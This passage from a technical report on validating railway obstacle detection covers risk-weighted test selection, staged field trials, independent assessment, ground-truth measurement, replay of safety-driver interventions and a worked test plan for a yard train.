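Real tests often omit some combinations, even in a small matrix. The ATO-Sense experiments with train drivers combined four apparent cube sizes, two colours and five settings of speed and train protection, which makes 40 possible combinations. The dataset contains 35 of them. For example, the Berlin drivers never saw a large cube at 160 km/h, so we cannot tell from their results how much size matters at that speed. A field test report should list untested combinations in the same way as results.

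### Choosing combinations by risk

Some combinations should get many more test encounters than others because they contribute more to the weighted sum introduced earlier. Suppose 40% of encounters involve a standing adult by day, with an estimated miss rate of 0.5%, and 4% involve a crouching person at night, with an estimated miss rate of 20%. The daytime encounters add 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate, while the night encounters add 0.8 even though they are a tenth as common.

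The team should then consider how much harm could result from missing each type of obstacle. Tagiew estimates from European accident figures for 2021 that about 70% of fatal railway accidents involve a train hitting a person and about 24% involve a train hitting a car. This supports testing encounters with people and cars most often. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a paper on a dataset for detecting people near railways, lists level crossings and unfenced track as places where outsiders can get onto open lines, so these are good test sites.

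Accident records alone are a poor guide, however. They rarely include obstacles that drivers stopped for in time, and they underrepresent rare but serious events, such as a rockfall derailing a full train. Interviews with drivers, near-miss reports and maintenance records can fill some of these gaps.

The estimated miss rates come mainly from benchmarks and simulation, which may leave out cases the component fails on. The team should therefore choose some combinations at random, perhaps a fifth of the total, instead of testing only where it expects problems.

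Two measures together show how complete a test is. The share of pairs covered shows how widely the team looked for faults, and the share of expected encounters that fall within tested combinations shows how much of normal service the results represent. A set of 25 encounters can cover all 219 pairs but less than 1% of the 2,880 combinations, and the combinations it covers might account for only a small part of the traffic. A test of the 25 most common combinations might represent most encounters but include no snow.

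### Restricting operation to tested conditions

If a team has not tested a condition, the safest response is to keep the vehicle out of it. Excluding night, snow and speeds above 70 km/h from the example matrix leaves 1,080 combinations. At 70 km/h, the train needs only 290 m to stop on dry, level track, so the team can also drop the 600 m distance, which leaves 810. That is still a lot, but the same number of encounters now provides more tests per combination on average.

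The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets such limits for road vehicles in Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. The system may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original regulation also limited the speed to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 37 m to stop from 60 km/h and 129 m from 130 km/h, so evidence for the original limit would not be enough for the new one.

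Limits can also change during a journey. In the Czech plan, the component reports how far its sensors can see, and the train reduces its speed to match. GlobalAutoRegs records similar proposals for road vehicles with impaired brakes or detection. If the component can detect obstacles up to a distance r, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop is

v = √(a²t² + 2ar) − at.

In fog that reduces the range to 150 m, a train braking at 0.7 m/s² after a one-second delay could run at up to about 50 km/h and still stop within that range. If the fog also makes the rails slippery and reduces the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the limit falls to about 42 km/h.

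The Czech plan applies this rule only where a train must run on sight or approaches an unprotected level crossing. Elsewhere, the plan notes, human drivers with in-cab signals already run at full speed in fog because signalling keeps trains apart. A railway could reasonably allow a driverless train to do the same on a well-fenced line. But at those speeds the railway could not rely on obstacle detection to protect someone on the track, and would have to justify the risk in another way in its safety case.

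If a train's speed limit is based on estimated visibility, an overestimate can let the train run too fast to stop in time. Suppose the component detects a large signal mast through fog at 300 m and reports that distance as its range, although it can detect a person only at 150 m. The train would run at about 71 km/h and hit a person on the track at about 52 km/h. The team should therefore test the range estimate with the smallest and least visible obstacle that the train must stop for, in fog that thickens during the approach.

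## How should a field test be run and judged?

A field test should put people near an automatic train only after safer tests have shown that the train rarely misses an obstacle. For the results to be credible, the team must freeze the software and set the pass criteria before the test, and keep an independent record of every obstacle. Railways have no agreed procedure for this, but rules for road vehicles cover many of the same steps.

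### Five stages, from shadow mode to restricted service

| Stage | Start when | Finish when | Suspend when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | An inspection confirms that the component cannot affect the controls | Recordings cover the planned light and weather, and engineers can explain the misses they found | The equipment distracts the driver or disturbs another system |
| Static tests | The sensors pass a calibration check on the parked train | The component reports each test object at the required range | The train moves unexpectedly |
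| Closed-track approaches | Brake tests confirm the stopping distance | The planned encounters meet the pass criteria | The train hits a dummy, a recorder fails or someone enters the closed area |
| Supervised running | The same software has passed the closed-track stage | The train completes the planned hours, and engineers can explain every intervention | An intervention may have prevented a collision |
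| Restricted service | The authority accepts the safety case | The operator has enough evidence to apply for wider limits | The component reports an obstacle too late, or conditions go beyond the permitted limits |

In shadow mode, passengers and the public face the ordinary risks of a train with a human driver. The driver should not see the component's display, because a report that the track is clear could make them less watchful.

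Static tests put staff close to the train. In one image from the Dutch trial, a person is walking across the track 12 to 13 m in front of the train. Staff can secure the brakes while they measure detection range, but the train must be able to move when they test whether detecting an obstacle keeps it from starting, so that test should use a dummy.

On a closed track, the people most at risk are those who place the obstacles, so the train should not move until each of them reports that they are clear of the line. The obstacles can also damage the train. *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment* (2026) describes tests in which rail vehicles ran over objects such as a shopping cart and a concrete block. Safety rules barred the main test vehicle from some of these runs, so the team used a freight wagon with the same sensors for those.

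Supervised running exposes yard staff, road users and people on other trains to risk. The safety driver can protect them only if there is still room to stop after the component fails to brake. Suppose the Dutch train is travelling at 20 km/h and the driver notices, 30 m from a person, that it has not braked. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to apply the brakes, the train would stop about 8 m short of the person. The operator must also monitor whether safety drivers are paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

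In restricted service, nobody on board can take over, so protection has to come from low speed, fences, trained yard staff and a readiness to suspend operation. A remote supervisor can help, but depends on the video link.

The people who run the test should not be able to overrule the people responsible for safety. Braakman and colleagues explain that in the Dutch trial, the test leader was responsible for carrying out the test plan but had no authority over safety.

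How much risk a test may impose on the public is disputed. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, in its original text, permits road tests only "without any risk to other road users", which no test in traffic can guarantee. Draft guidance for the United Nations rules allows for the possibility of collisions during testing. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require the manufacturer to find the cause of each collision and, if the automated system contributed, to show before approval how it fixed the problem.

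### Fixing the software and the pass criteria

The frozen version should include the network, its confidence threshold, the tracker, the map and the camera calibration. The train should record a code identifying all of these at the start of every run. The European regulation similarly requires software to output its own version if the manufacturer can change the software without changing a label or part.

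The Dutch team made minor updates in its final week, which made sense because it was trying to get a new system working. During an assessment, though, fixes should wait until the end, because even a minor update to the detector could change which people it misses.

The pass criteria must specify what counts as a correct report. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* gives the example of accepting any report within 2 m of the real object, which would be dangerous on a railway. If a person is standing in the middle of the track and the component places them 1.9 m to one side, the report counts as correct, even though it puts them about 1.2 m outside the nearest rail, where the Dutch train would only slow down. A railway should therefore require the report to place the person in the right zone.

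Regulators disagree about how much to rely on such criteria. The European regulation calls for pass and fail criteria that testers can derive for every safety-relevant combination of conditions. The UN rules rely less on them, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. That flexibility has the advantages described earlier, but it also gives manufacturers more freedom to choose favourable evidence. A team working under the UN rules can partly avoid this problem by recording its own criteria with the assessor before the first run.

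### Keeping the assessment independent of the developers

Developers should not use recordings from the assessment to train the network, choose its threshold or adjust the tracker. The team should reserve whole days and, if possible, whole sites for the assessment, not just individual images. If developers study a miss from the assessment and retrain the network to correct it, those recordings become tuning data, and the next assessment needs new ones.

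Testing at a separate site is a good way to check whether the component works in unfamiliar places. But if a train will only work in one yard, results from that yard are more relevant. The team can then reserve dates, clothing and obstacle positions for the test instead, and limit its claim to that yard.

The engineers operating the system should not know whether a run has a dummy obstacle or where it is. Otherwise they might restart a computer or clean a lens just before a difficult run. The assessor can draw the positions at random and give them only to the people who place the dummies and control access to the track. Some runs should have no dummy, because if every run had one, a train that stopped at random points on each run might appear to detect some of them.

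Under the European regulation, the approval authority similarly chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, and it must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Soft targets must match real road users in the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors. A dummy with no body heat would therefore be a poor target for a thermal camera, even if it looks human to an ordinary camera.

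Views differ on whether the test organisation needs accreditation. A European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs names ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of laboratories, as useful guidance but would not require accreditation. Accreditation would give outsiders more reason to trust the measurements, but requiring it could exclude expert railway teams that lack an accredited laboratory. At a minimum, the assessor should be independent of the developer, keep a copy of the raw data and decide doubtful cases.

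### Establishing the ground truth

A surveyor can measure a stationary dummy's position from fixed marks beside the track. The test team also needs the train's position at every moment, which usually comes from a satellite receiver combined with motion sensors. A correction signal known as RTK can reduce the satellite error to a few centimetres under open sky. Ordinary satellite positioning can be several metres off, so it could not by itself confirm the 1 m accuracy that the Dutch team reported for its LiDAR. The Dutch team also used a 50 m tape.

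Engineers must subtract the distance from the antenna to the front of the train and synchronise all the clocks. A clock error of 0.1 seconds shifts the measured distance by 0.56 m at 20 km/h and by 2.8 m at 100 km/h.

A moving dummy can carry its own satellite receiver to record its position. Where buildings or station roofs block satellite signals, cameras or LiDAR beside the track can record its position instead. The *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* cites work by Krajewski and others that used drones as reference sensors. Whatever the method, the reference must not depend on the sensors under test.

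### Finding misses in shadow mode

In shadow mode nobody has placed the obstacles, so engineers have to search afterwards for those the component missed. They can start with moments when the driver braked hard or sounded the horn but the component reported nothing. This finds some dangerous cases but leaves out obstacles that the driver also missed and people who moved away before the driver reacted.

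Engineers can also reprocess the recordings with a larger, slower detector and use later images to interpret earlier ones. *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (2023) does this by repairing gaps in the output of an ordinary detector and tracker, such as those caused by one vehicle hiding another. Because the method starts from existing detections, it is better suited to filling gaps than to finding a person the detector never reported. The study also covers only road vehicles.

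Railways can use a simpler method for stationary obstacles. Once the train is close to an object, engineers can work out the object's position and calculate where it should have appeared in earlier images. They can then measure how late the component reported it.

Human reviewers need to watch some recordings in full to find objects that every program missed. Suppose they watch 50 hours chosen at random from 1,000 and find two people whom every program missed. The best estimate for all 1,000 hours is 40 missed people, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 144.

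A method from wildlife surveys, called capture-recapture, estimates how many objects both the component and the reviewers missed. Suppose the component reports 90 people near the track, reviewers working separately find 80, and 76 people are on both lists. The estimated total is

N = 90 × 80 / 76 ≈ 95,

so the component missed about 5% of them. This assumes that the component and the reviewers miss people independently. If another ten people in dark clothing were invisible to both, the true total would be about 105 and the component would have missed 14%. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

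Some checks need no ground truth. The *Review* mentions a formal language for writing rules that a detector's output must follow. For example, a rule could require that a person in the middle of the image not disappear for half a second and then return. Such a rule can flag interrupted detections, but not a person the detector misses entirely.

### Would the train have stopped without the safety driver?

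When a safety driver brakes, nobody sees what the train would have done otherwise. Engineers can investigate by replaying the sensor recordings through the same software. If the component had already reported the obstacle and sent a braking signal, they only need to calculate where the train would have stopped.

Replay is harder to use for working out what would have happened if the component had reported nothing, because the real train slowed down and its cameras took extra images. Playing these back at normal speed would give the component more time than it would have had if the train had not braked. But a train on rails passes the same points whether or not it brakes, so engineers can select images by position. At 20 km/h and ten images a second, they would use one image for every 0.56 m of track.

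Suppose the safety driver's brakes take effect 30 m before a stationary dummy. The Dutch train needs 14 m to stop from 20 km/h once its brakes act, so it stops 16 m short. Without the driver, it would have needed a report at least 19.6 m from the dummy to avoid hitting it, allowing one second for the delay. The recordings cover that point, so there are two possible results:

| First report in the replay | Conclusion |
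| --- | --- |
| At 24 m | The train would have stopped about 4 m short |
| After 19.6 m, or never | The driver prevented a collision |

If the brakes had taken effect at 40 m, the train would have stopped 26 m away and there would be no images from the last few metres before the deadline. Engineers could simulate them, but the result would then depend on how realistic they were. Replay also works less well for a moving person, who might have left the track or walked further onto it if the train had arrived sooner.

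Wild and colleagues describe hybrid tests that keep the real perception system and simulate other parts of the railway. A replay that calculates the train's braking is one such test. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require road vehicle manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a replay, this documentation should include the camera positions for which no real images exist.

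The team should report both the total number of interventions and the number proven to be rescues. Counting every intervention as a failure would include precautionary braking and could make drivers reluctant to act, while counting only proven rescues would leave out cases that replay cannot settle. The team should treat those unsettled cases as misses when judging whether the component passed.

### A complete plan for a yard train

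A hypothetical team wants to start supervised automatic running of a train that has the same brakes and cameras as the Dutch train. It will move between sidings at up to 20 km/h in a fenced yard, where the people most likely to be on the track are adult staff.

The train needs 19.6 m to stop and must leave a gap of 15 m. Adding 3.5 m for a 10% error in the camera's distance measurement brings the total to 38.1 m, so the team sets the required range at 40 m. The Dutch camera pair's 50 m range would exceed this by 10 m, which the train covers in 1.8 seconds.

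| Part of the plan | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | In dry daylight, the component reports at most 1% of adults on the track too late |
| Encounters | 473 approaches at 20 km/h, with at most one miss allowed |
| Dummies | Half in reflective vests and half in dark clothing; half standing, a quarter crouching and a quarter lying |
| Positions | The assessor draws a new track, distance and background for each run, including curves and switches |
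| Other runs | 120 runs with no obstacle on the track, some with a dummy 3 m from the rails or a wagon on the next track |
| Definition of a miss | The component does not report the dummy on the track by 40 m, or loses it for more than half a second before the train stops |
| Measurements | True and reported positions, time of first report, brake command, stopping point, light, weather and software version |
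| False alarms | At most three needless stops in the 120 runs |

Each approach should begin at least 100 m from the dummy so that the train can reach full speed before it comes within range. Where a parked wagon hides the track until the train is 30 m away, no component can meet the 40 m requirement. The team should test such places separately at a lower speed. With the same gap and error allowance, the limit there would be about 15 km/h.

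The 593 runs would take about 99 hours at ten minutes each. *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment* reports 197 runs over objects in eight days. At that pace, the yard test would take 24 days, which is long but feasible.

The assessor may discard a run only for a reason listed in advance, such as a failed recorder or a dummy that fell over, and must decide before seeing the component's output. At most one miss in 473 supports the 1% limit with 95% confidence for this mix of dummies. The results for each posture are less certain: even if the component found all 118 lying dummies, the upper limit on the miss rate for people lying on the track would be 2.5%.

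A test of 299 encounters with no misses supports the same 1% limit as the longer test, which some people would object to because it allows the train to miss a person once. But a component that misses only 0.1% of people has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one. The longer test is therefore less likely to reject a good component, and no more likely to accept one that misses 1% of people.

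One miss should still halt the test while engineers secure the data and look for the cause. They can repeat the same set-up ten times without adding those runs to the total. If the component misses the dummy in most of these repeats, it has a repeatable fault and should fail, whatever the overall count. If it finds the dummy every time, the test can continue with the same software, and a second miss means failure. If the developers change the software at any point, the count restarts at zero.

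A pass would justify supervised running among yard staff on the tested tracks, with a safety driver on board, at up to 20 km/h in dry daylight. Before removing the safety driver, the operator would also need the results of supervised running and an estimate of how often people are on the track, and the authority would have to accept the remaining risk. Rain, darkness and higher speeds would each need further tests.

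### What must the team repeat after a change?

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| Retrained network, new threshold or new tracker | Replay of old recordings, then the full set of encounters |
| New camera type or position | Calibration, static tests and the full set of encounters |
| Identical replacement camera | Calibration and a short set of approaches |
| New brake software | Brake tests, a new calculation of the required range and some complete approaches |
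| Updated map | Runs over the altered section, with obstacles on and beside the track |
| New yard or route | Survey, map check and encounters at the new site |

Under the European regulation, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any change to the sensors or how they are installed, and the authority must assess it. Changes to the braking software may need less work. The *Review* describes designs with a fixed specification of what perception and planning must each provide, which would let engineers reuse perception results with a different planner. But if the new software brakes later, a detection distance that used to be sufficient may be too short.

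A map can cause failures even when the detector is unchanged. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) tested a train's obstacle detection on a virtual test bench. When an object was on the neighbouring track, the software wrongly triggered a stop. According to the study, the cause was a simple map with only 27 points over 1.5 km, or about one every 58 m. If software joins such points with straight lines, the mapped track can be 1.4 m off in a curve with a radius of 300 m.

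The same study tested increasingly large obstacles. Detection was stable for objects smaller than 2 m but unreliable for larger ones, because the default settings did not group a larger object's LiDAR points into one object. Engineers should therefore retest large obstacles as well as small ones after a change.

The main dispute is over whether learned software needs a full retest after each of its frequent updates. Koopman warns that any update may invalidate earlier experience, which supports a full retest. But with weekly updates, three new versions would appear before the 24-day yard test of the first was complete. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators instead check how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would let companies correct dangerous faults quickly.

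Only tests of the new network can measure its miss rate, however well a company manages this process. A yard operator can reduce the conflict between updating the network and testing it by grouping routine updates into one or two releases a year and keeping the tested version in service until the next one passes. If a dangerous fault needs an urgent fix, the operator can suspend automatic running or return to supervised running until the new version has completed its own test encounters.
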